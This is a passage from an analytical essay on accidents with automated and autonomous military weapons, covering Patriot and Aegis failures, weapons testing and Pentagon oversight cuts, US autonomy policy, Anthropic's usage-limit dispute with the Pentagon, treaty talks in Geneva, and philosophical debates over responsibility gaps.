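The third accident Ding describes involved navigation. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the computerised steering system into backup mode, which allowed sailors at different stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the Navy had modernised it without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the sailors on the bridge were also exhausted and poorly trained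 on the system, as high-reliability theory would predict.

Ding's only example of success is the Kabul airlift of August 2021. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had developed a flight-planning program through repeated trials with its users. The evacuation carried more than 120,000 people, and the number of flights overloaded the program. Users described what they needed, and the programmers got fixes working within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission with lower stakes than a missile launch, and that constant revision may not suit nuclear command systems.

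Three accidents and one success are thin evidence for a general theory. All four cases are American, which Ding attributes to his access to records and interviewees. More seriously, he does not count the systems contractors built by the waterfall method that worked safely for decades. Since the method was standard, there must be many. His second test is also hard to fail, because after almost any accident an investigator can find an early design decision that looks bad. Ding's theory is most useful for explaining why a fault stays in a system after somebody has reported it, which neither rival theory explains well.

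### Safety competes with other aims

Armed forces may also knowingly accept a risk of accidents to gain a military advantage. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, discusses this trade-off. A commander planning a surprise attack may prefer to keep radio silence, even if that means he cannot monitor an autonomous weapon or shut it down. He may also not want the weapon to be too predictable, because the enemy could then anticipate its actions.

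UNIDIR mostly sides with Perrow. It expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, so it expects accidents however careful their owners are. Machine learning makes this worse because engineers cannot prove how a trained system will behave and can only test it in a range of situations. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted much more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Such a weapon would also face an enemy trying to make it fail.

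High-reliability theorists think that backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. UNIDIR sides with Perrow's followers, who argue that each backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, and that people take more risks when they think something will catch their mistakes. NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, for example, came from messages meant to check that its communication lines worked.

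UNIDIR's evidence comes largely from nuclear reactors, space shuttles and aircraft autopilots, because few autonomous weapons existed at the time. This evidence supports the claim that careful organisations still have serious accidents, but it does not show how often. An army deciding whether to field a weapon needs to know whether to expect an accident every month or every 50 years.

### Who decides when testing is over

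Testing always ends before engineers have found every fault, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Let q be the chance that another month of tests will reveal a serious fault in time to correct it, H the harm the fault would otherwise cause and D the cost of a month's delay. Another month is worthwhile if

qH > D.

Suppose q is 5 per cent, H is 400 and D is 10, with H and D in the same units. Another month of testing has an expected benefit of 20 and the delay causes a loss of 10, so testing should continue. But most of the harm would fall on soldiers and civilians, while the delay counts against the programme's manager. If he bears the full loss from delay but only a quarter of the harm, the month seems to him to be worth 5, which is less than the 10 lost to delay, and he will stop testing without thinking himself reckless.

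War raises D because soldiers may die while waiting for the weapon. It can therefore be right to field a weapon with known faults, and the Army had good reason to send Patriot to the Gulf before it had learned much about Scuds. Fear of a rival has a similar effect in peacetime, but nobody can measure the harm of being a year behind, so people can easily exaggerate it.

Money already spent often influences the decision to field a faulty system, though it should not. Ding quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because "they had already spent all this money on it".

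A test can also be too easy. Ding cites a congressional audit, published three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, which found that crews testing Aegis could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of each threat. In the early 1990s, GAO described flaws in military software testing more generally, including inaccurate models and a failure to test whole systems together.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

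In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check weapons independently of the services buying them, partly because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon procurement, said that the Air Force's own testers may not "have the clout" to get a problem fixed, but that the office's annual report attracts attention from the press and Congress.

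In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said that this would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that it had risen back to 45 by January 2026, and that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some of those removed had been cancelled or merged.

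The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They may not be neutral witnesses, since their colleagues had just lost their jobs. GAO does not identify a weapon that has hurt anyone because of the cuts, but undocumented faults are hard to identify in advance.

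The office is even less involved with weapons that the services buy through a fast-track process called the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of them. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff worried that the services had an incentive to use the fast track to avoid tests, though this worry is not evidence that they have done so.

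Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that, according to sources, the cuts were at least partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield. Hegseth's stated reasons do not include this.

By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter of protest from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Outsiders had used those reports to learn which faults the Pentagon already knew about.

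The Pentagon has partly accepted advice that resembles Ding's. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and getting continuous user feedback. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 changes GAO proposed, partly with five and not at all with one. According to the letter from Congress, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026.

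Two drones that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters show how companies can treat testing. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to the company's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The crash was expensive, but test flights are meant to find such faults. Anduril said that flying its prototype semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of testing, according to Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*. Skipping those parts may be sensible if they cover a way of flying that the finished drone will not use, but somebody without a stake in the schedule should check this.

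### Smaller wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) propose in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that wars other than those between great powers make armed forces more likely to deploy unreliable AI early. These wars include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They often last for years, and each month of delay hurts a side that is short of people and afraid of losing. If making an AI system safer also makes it slower or less capable, commanders may accept the less safe version and connect it to intelligence, logistics or command.

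Kempkey and colleagues call this hypothesis the most speculative part of their paper and do not estimate the size of the effect. The hypothesis depends on commanders fearing defeat more than malfunction, and on safety measures reducing performance. They point out that war could instead make commanders more cautious about unpredictable machines, because a failure in battle can be disastrous. They are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that competition over AI would create anyway.

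Dhahran only partly fits the hypothesis. A war against a weaker state put Patriot to a use its designers had not planned for, and programmers changed its software in a hurry. But the same war produced the Israeli recordings that revealed the clock error, which had gone unnoticed during years of peacetime use.

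## Safeguards and the new failures they can bring

Programmers added a more accurate time routine to Patriot for the Gulf conflict, but by Skeel's account this improvement made an old error dangerous. Similarly, each safeguard prevents some failures but can cause others by breaking, slowing the crew down or making them overconfident.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it can introduce |
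|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | A machine's wrong choice of target | Delay, or approval without real checking |
| Limits on area, time and target | Attacks far from the intended place or long after launch | Wrong attacks inside the limits, which nobody is watching |
| Realistic testing | Faults and specification gaps | Reliance on results that no longer apply |
| Automatic shutdown | A weapon that nobody can stop | No defence when the crew needs it |
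| A second, independent sensor | Misidentification | Missed threats, or confusion when computers combine the data |
| No automation | All errors by the machine | Human error, slower defence and more people in danger |

### Approval, limits, shutdown and testing

Human approval works best when there is plenty of time. Phalanx opens fire at about two kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in less than seven seconds. If an operator takes four seconds to approve the shot, the missile is 800 metres away when the gun starts firing. Officers deciding whether to board a cargo ship have much longer, though automation bias can still make their approval a formality.

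Teaching people to distrust machines can also make them too distrustful. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a paper for the American research organisation CNA, describes troops in Iraq and Afghanistan who chose familiar but less capable weapons over new ones, or did without. Training with the new equipment before deployment helped, because the troops learned what it could and could not do.

Limits on area, time and target still apply when nobody can contact the weapon, so they matter most for drones released without a link. But they only work if the weapon can correctly tell whether it is within them. If a drone uses satellite navigation to stay inside a ten-kilometre square, an enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals could shift the area it actually covers onto a village. Lewis observes that communication breakdowns cause many problems in military operations, but that people usually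 sort them out before they do any damage. People can't do this with a weapon they can't contact.

An automatic shutdown suits a torpedo, which is fairly harmless once its motor stops. A gun that is a ship's last defence has no such safe state. If software shuts the gun down whenever a track looks odd, it will sometimes do so during a real attack, and an enemy who learns which tracks trigger a shutdown can cause one deliberately.

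The main danger of testing is that people keep trusting the results after the weapon has changed. Lewis points out that a system that keeps learning in use may no longer be the one the testers examined. An army can switch off learning before the tests, but then the weapon can't adapt when the enemy changes tactics. Engineers have to update it by hand, and each update needs its own tests.

### Adding a second sensor

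The imaginary radar in the Patriot example detected 99 per cent of missiles and misclassified 0.5 per cent of other tracks as missiles. Suppose engineers add a camera that detects 95 per cent of missiles and misclassifies 2 per cent of other tracks, with errors independent of the radar's. With 100 missiles among 100,000 tracks, the numbers of missed missiles and false alarms depend on how the computer combines the two sensors' readings.

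| Rule for raising the alarm | Missiles caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Radar and camera must agree | 94 | 10 | 90% |
| Either one is enough | 99.95 | 2,488 | 4% |

If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the system misses six missiles instead of one. That trade-off may be good over a busy airport but terrible for a ship with 300 people aboard. In thick cloud the camera would detect nothing, so the crew would have to ignore it or stop firing.

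Connecting sensors can also create errors that none of them would make alone, as may have happened when the Vincennes and the Sides shared their tracks of the Iranian airliner.

### Machines compared with people

Without automation, people make the decisions, and they also kill by mistake. When the Gettysburg fired at friendly jets, officers rather than a computer made the decision. The case for automation is that machines might make fewer such mistakes.

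Lewis looked at four common fears about military AI: that it will destroy humanity, that it is unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what it does, and that it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. He concluded that the risk, measured in civilian casualties and friendly fire, was low. Some of the fears were based on technology that didn't exist, and others didn't account for the planning, rules and orders that shape an attack long before anyone fires. He was more worried about practical problems such as biased training data and overconfident operators.

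This was a judgement about how armed forces work, not a measured accident rate. There was very little experience to measure when Lewis wrote, because no American weapon had yet needed the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons. Part of his argument is also out of date. He expected military AI to consist of programs that each do one job, and thought general AI was far off, if it was possible at all. By 2026 the Pentagon was using general-purpose language models, and a chatbot had produced the false report about the Chinese ship.

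Lewis has better evidence about human error. Analysts studied several hundred incidents in Afghanistan to find out why international forces were killing and injuring civilians, and found that soldiers' misidentifications were an important cause. The military learned from the studies how often this happened. Lewis suggests that AI could reduce such mistakes, and could also warn commanders when the risk to civilians near a target has changed since planners estimated it. But new technology doesn't automatically make attacks safer for civilians. The Afghanistan studies also found that remotely piloted drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties.

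Scholars also disagree about how good a machine needs to be. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that it must be perfect, because we expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that a machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Lewis favours their standard because real soldiers are not perfect, and adds that if a machine proved safer, the laws of war might require states to use it. The answer will vary from job to job. Software can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but it may not be able to tell an insurgent from a farmer who carries a gun for self-defence.

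A machine with a lower error rate can do more harm in total if it is used more often. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks and carry out 500 attacks, making 10 mistakes. A machine hits the wrong target in only 1 per cent, but because it is cheap and puts no crew at risk, commanders order 1,500 attacks and it makes 15 mistakes. The extra attacks might be justified, but the lower error rate alone doesn't show that civilians are better off.

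### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

Its other requirements are more specific, and several are meant to prevent unintended engagements, a term that also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders. Under the 2023 text:

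- A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.
- Engineers must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly if it does something unintended, and test later changes to make sure they have not weakened safety features.
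- A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially.

The last rule would apply if an army developed an autonomous weapon for missions that put only decoy drones at risk, then used it alongside crewed vehicles. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, even though these vehicles have no crew to protect.

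Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision seemed meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they now had a clear procedure to follow. A review process that can prevent bad projects can also make approval easier to get.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update could change any of the 2023 requirements. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces after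 such an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon.

A Senate committee wanted to write the existing reviews into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could supply the accident rates missing from most of these debates. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check the weapons, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Liang thought the bill's prospects were uncertain because the House version was less specific.

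### Anthropic's limits

A supplier can also restrict how an armed force uses its product. The AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

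In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

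Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two legal designations against it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless" and unconstitutionally retaliatory, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

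Limits like Anthropic's can help if the supplier knows better than the customer what its model does badly. They also make the customer depend on the supplier's future decisions. A government lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it. That may be a fair answer to the blacklisting, but it also shows that such limits can do little to prevent accidents, because the Pentagon can buy a different model from a company that accepts all lawful uses. That model may be no more reliable in an autonomous weapon.

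### The Geneva conference

A treaty could set limits for many countries at once. Diplomats have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states still do not share a definition of the weapons a treaty would cover.

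Jurist reported that most of the governments taking part thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

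The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

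Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Thöni's description will look right if the experts produce a text that Russia and the United States accept, but either country can still stop it from becoming binding. The consensus rule that gives them this veto is also a safeguard, because it protects states from having rules imposed on them and keeps the main military powers involved. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without a veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

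It is unclear how many accidents a treaty would prevent. Lewis argues that outlawing drones that hunt civilians requires no new agreement, since the laws of war already forbid attacking civilians. But those laws contain little about friendly fire, and a navy can follow them and still shoot at its own ships. A treaty could help by requiring limits on where and for how long weapons can operate, which are now largely up to each state. The ban Stop Killer Robots wants on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect guns like Phalanx.

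### Does every remedy create the next problem?

Some critics of technology would say that new failures of this kind are unavoidable. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote *The Technological Society* (1954), argued that technical progress always brings losses and raises more problems than it solves. His term "technique" covered any method designed for efficiency, including ways of organising people. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued more narrowly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that tools and institutions help people up to a certain point, after which further growth defeats their purpose. In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies increasingly have to manage dangers created by their own industry and science, often by using more of the same science.

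After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, American commanders took a precaution that led to a new failure. They put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, so by Hawley's account an order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. This doesn't show that the precaution did more harm than good, because nobody knows whether it had saved other aircraft before then.

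The measures international forces took in Afghanistan are a counterexample. General Stanley McChrystal, their commander, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often, and surveillance teams spent longer learning what normal life in an area looked like. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Lewis reports that these forces caused fewer civilian casualties over time and credits the measures, although other changes in the war may have contributed.

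The measures took planning time and surveillance flights, and a patrol with less artillery support may have been in more danger. But McChrystal believed that civilian casualties were undermining the whole mission, so the measures also served a military purpose. Nobody has shown that they did comparable harm. They are also technique in Ellul's broad sense, so they count against his claim that technique always raises more problems than it solves.

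Illich's version fits the evidence better because it allows for remedies that work. The timing of a safeguard also matters. The standby rule added a step just before firing, when an officer had only seconds to remember how the rule worked, whereas the Afghan measures moved decisions to when people had time to think. NORAD's separate test site made it much harder for a test scenario to appear on live warning screens and gave duty officers nothing extra to do in a crisis.

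## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

A Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, and the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in 2024. In both cases the crew was trying to defend itself and identification equipment had failed. US Central Command disciplined nobody for the first shootdown, but the Navy relieved the ship's captain over the second.

People can be responsible for a harm in different ways. They may have to answer for it, which means explaining what they did and perhaps apologising. They may deserve blame, and with it resentment or punishment. Or they may have to pay for the damage. Much of the disagreement about who is responsible for harm done by military machines comes from treating these three kinds of responsibility as the same.

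### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) starts with how we assign responsibility for harm caused by ordinary objects. If a candle burns down a house, we hold the person who lit it responsible, unless the candle exploded. In that case we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the owner could not have prepared for it. Likewise, a machine's operator is responsible for the behavior its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for any other behavior.

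No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say the software was sound and the mistake came from what the rover had learned on Mars.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies this problem to war with the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has a reason for the attack, such as avoiding the need to guard prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but it isn't clear whom to charge when an autonomous aircraft does it.

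The two papers together give this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the facts that led to it.
2. The people who design, deploy and operate a learning weapon can neither control nor foresee its particular attacks.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the deaths it causes.
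5. A just war requires that somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it.
6. Therefore, armed forces should not use such weapons.

Step 4 is the responsibility gap. Matthias stops there because he thinks societies will not give up learning machines and will need new rules for them. Sparrow adds the last two steps. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

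The argument does not cover most of the accidents in earlier sections. Phalanx follows fixed rules, and Sparrow compares existing weapons of this kind to long-range artillery, where the officer who ordered the shot is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. But Sparrow adds that a similar problem arises when a person decides to fire and relies on a computer to identify the target, as the Patriot crews did.

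### Testing the premises

Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the designer. If the manufacturer has told the buyer that the weapon may attack the wrong target, the buyer takes on that risk. And the more a weapon learns, the less its behaviour reflects what its programmers wrote, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The first reason applies only if the manufacturer discloses what it knows. The second is weaker if the army switches off the weapon's learning before testing it, because engineers can then measure how often it makes mistakes, even though they still can't read its rules.

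Matthias anticipates this reply. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible when one occurs. He is right if premise 1 requires control over each attack, because knowing the error rate does not provide that control. But if premise 1 requires only control over the risk, the error rate is the information a designer or commander needs.

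Sparrow compares learning weapons to child soldiers when he considers whether the commander is responsible. Children make enough of their own choices that the adults who send them into battle don't control what they do, but the children don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects learning weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future, and thinks blaming the commander would risk punishing her for decisions she did not make. But the comparison also weakens his argument, because most people would blame an officer for sending a child to fight, even if he couldn't predict whom the child would shoot.

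Premise 2 is most convincing for the operator, who may have only a label on a screen and six seconds to decide. It hardly applies to the state. Premise 1 does not excuse the state either, because it is about when a person deserves blame, and a state can explain, apologise and pay compensation even if it did not foresee the harm.

Sparrow defends premise 3 by arguing that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. If machines could suffer like that, their destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and replacing soldiers with them would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges premise 3, but no weapon described so far is a plausible candidate for punishment.

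### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019) gives the most direct reply to premise 2 in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He accepts that responsibility requires control and asks what a commander controls. On his definition, she controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region therefore controls whether there is any risk of a bombing, but not whether the drone bombs one particular column, since in a similar situation it might have bombed another or none.

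Himmelreich supports this with two examples. In the first, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. He can't control which of them dies, but that doesn't excuse him. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. She meant well and may deserve no blame, but she still has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk.

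If responsibility requires control, and the commander has no control over the particular bombing, then she is not responsible for that bombing. Himmelreich accepts this conclusion and holds her responsible for the risk instead. Other philosophers deny that responsibility requires control, which allows luck to affect what people are responsible for.

Suppose testers tell a commander that a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, and she orders 200 attacks. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, and it is fair to ask her why she accepted it. If the manufacturer has hidden a fault and the true rate is one in 50, the chance is about 98 per cent. She accepted only the 18 per cent risk, so the manufacturer should answer for the difference.

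The Oxford Uehiro Centre makes a similar distinction in a blog post on autonomous weapons. There is no responsibility gap if people deploy a weapon knowing that it will commit war crimes, and a gap is most plausible when they did not know that it could. In a thesis on autonomous systems, Porter holds the people who chose to delegate responsible, even though they later lost control of the system and no longer knew what it was doing. Porter also blames them if their purpose did not justify the risk.

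In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the people who decide on the use of force must remain responsible for it, but that refusing AI that could reasonably protect civilians or friendly troops may leave a commander with dirty hands. A captain who leaves an automatic gun on manual must therefore also answer for the risks of that choice.

Himmelreich's reply explains who must answer for a harm better than it explains who is to blame. He leaves open when a commander is blameworthy and how unlikely an outcome can be before she no longer has to answer for it. Sparrow asked whom to put on trial for killing prisoners, and an officer who took a reasonable risk and explains it honestly is not a war criminal. Sparrow's conclusion is still too strong, because a victim's family can learn who decided to send the weapon and why, even if nobody goes to prison.

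### Many people who each did little

Often no single decision causes a military accident. The British inquiry into the Tornado listed eight contributory factors, and different people were in charge of different ones. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) uses the term "distributed moral action" for good or bad results that come from many actions, none of them good or bad in itself.

Floridi thinks that because ethics focuses on intentions, it often misses harm that nobody intended. Alice and Bob may each act with a different aim and together cause a disaster that neither intended. Investigators who look for a culpable intention will find none and may conclude that nobody is responsible. Floridi proposes starting with the people affected and asking whether they are worse off. If they are, he would hold everyone whose actions helped cause the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended,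 unless there is a reason to exempt them. He borrows partly from strict liability, the legal rule that someone can owe damages without having done anything wrong.

At Dhahran, Floridi's approach would hold responsible the programmers who missed some of the time conversions, the officials who sent a vague warning and the people who delivered the corrected software too late. Questioning all of them could help prevent another accident, but punishing them all would treat a transport clerk like an official who had the data and did not do the calculation. This objection carries less weight against Floridi's approach because it is concerned more with preventing harm than with punishing individuals. But people who expect to be held fully responsible for whatever follows may be slower to report what they know.

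### Paying without fault, and leaving a gap open

A state can also compensate victims' families without first establishing who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

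The money closed only part of the gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that separates an accountability gap (nobody explains the harm publicly), a culpability gap (nobody deserves blame) and a compensation gap (nobody pays). A payment without an admission closes the compensation gap, but it can widen the accountability gap if the state treats the payment as the end of the matter.

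Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because a person has two duties, can't fulfil both and will do something regrettable either way, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope by convincing themselves that the choice was not tragic, by making it and living with the guilt, or by passing it to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Passing it to a machine may spare everyone that burden, but only if people don't insist on finding someone to blame.

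In a military case, a battery might have one interceptor left while two missiles head for two villages. A rule that officials settled in advance could spare a young officer from choosing who dies, and blaming her afterwards may achieve nothing. Whoever wrote the rule should still defend it. Danaher says only that responsibility gaps are sometimes good, and his argument does not excuse a manufacturer that ignored a fault, because correcting a fault is not a tragic choice.

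He also describes a more radical reply by Daniel Tigard. Tigard argues that if a machine can't deserve blame and no person is connected to the harm in the right way, then nobody was ever a proper target for blame, so no responsibility is missing. That may be logically consistent, but a dead soldier's parents could reasonably reply that the army chose to arrange things so that nobody would be connected to the harm in that way.

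### The moral crumple zone

People tend to find someone to blame, and they may choose the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest person, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

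One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots could not feel each other's control inputs, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the stall became extreme, the computer classified the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then returned whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

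Elish acknowledges that the pilots made a serious error, but she argues that the autopilot's certification assumed a pilot could take over in time. If the autopilot hands over control as designed, the system counts as having worked, so only the human can have failed.

Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, before anyone has examined the machine.

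The military cases fit Elish's idea only partly. The Navy's public summary on the Gettysburg listed human failings and left out the broken identification equipment, much as Elish would predict. An Army board also wanted to reprimand the officer whose order to ready the launchers set off the shot at Nathan White's jet. But the Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen escaped blame, as did the captain of the Vincennes. An armed force has reasons to protect its crews as well as its equipment, and when it protects both, nobody is held responsible. Elish identifies a risk, but she works from a few famous accidents, which don't show how common it is.

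Her warning also applies to Himmelreich's reply. A commander is responsible for the risk she chose, but she chose very little of that risk if her superiors sent her the gun, told her it was safe and gave her no other defence.

### What the law requires

Criminal law distinguishes between states of mind. A person acts with intent if she means to cause a result or knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. She is reckless if she knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

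The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers think this excludes recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Neither court treated an honest mistake as a war crime. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to stop them. But this rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine can't do.

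Castellanos-Jankiewicz concluded in November 2026 that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if her weapon causes unforeseeable deaths while nobody can observe it. That seems right for a weapon sent against a proper military target. It is less clear for the drones in Zaporizhzhia, because anyone who deliberately sends a weapon to attack an ordinary petrol station intends to attack a civilian object, even if the weapon selects which of the station's tanks to hit.

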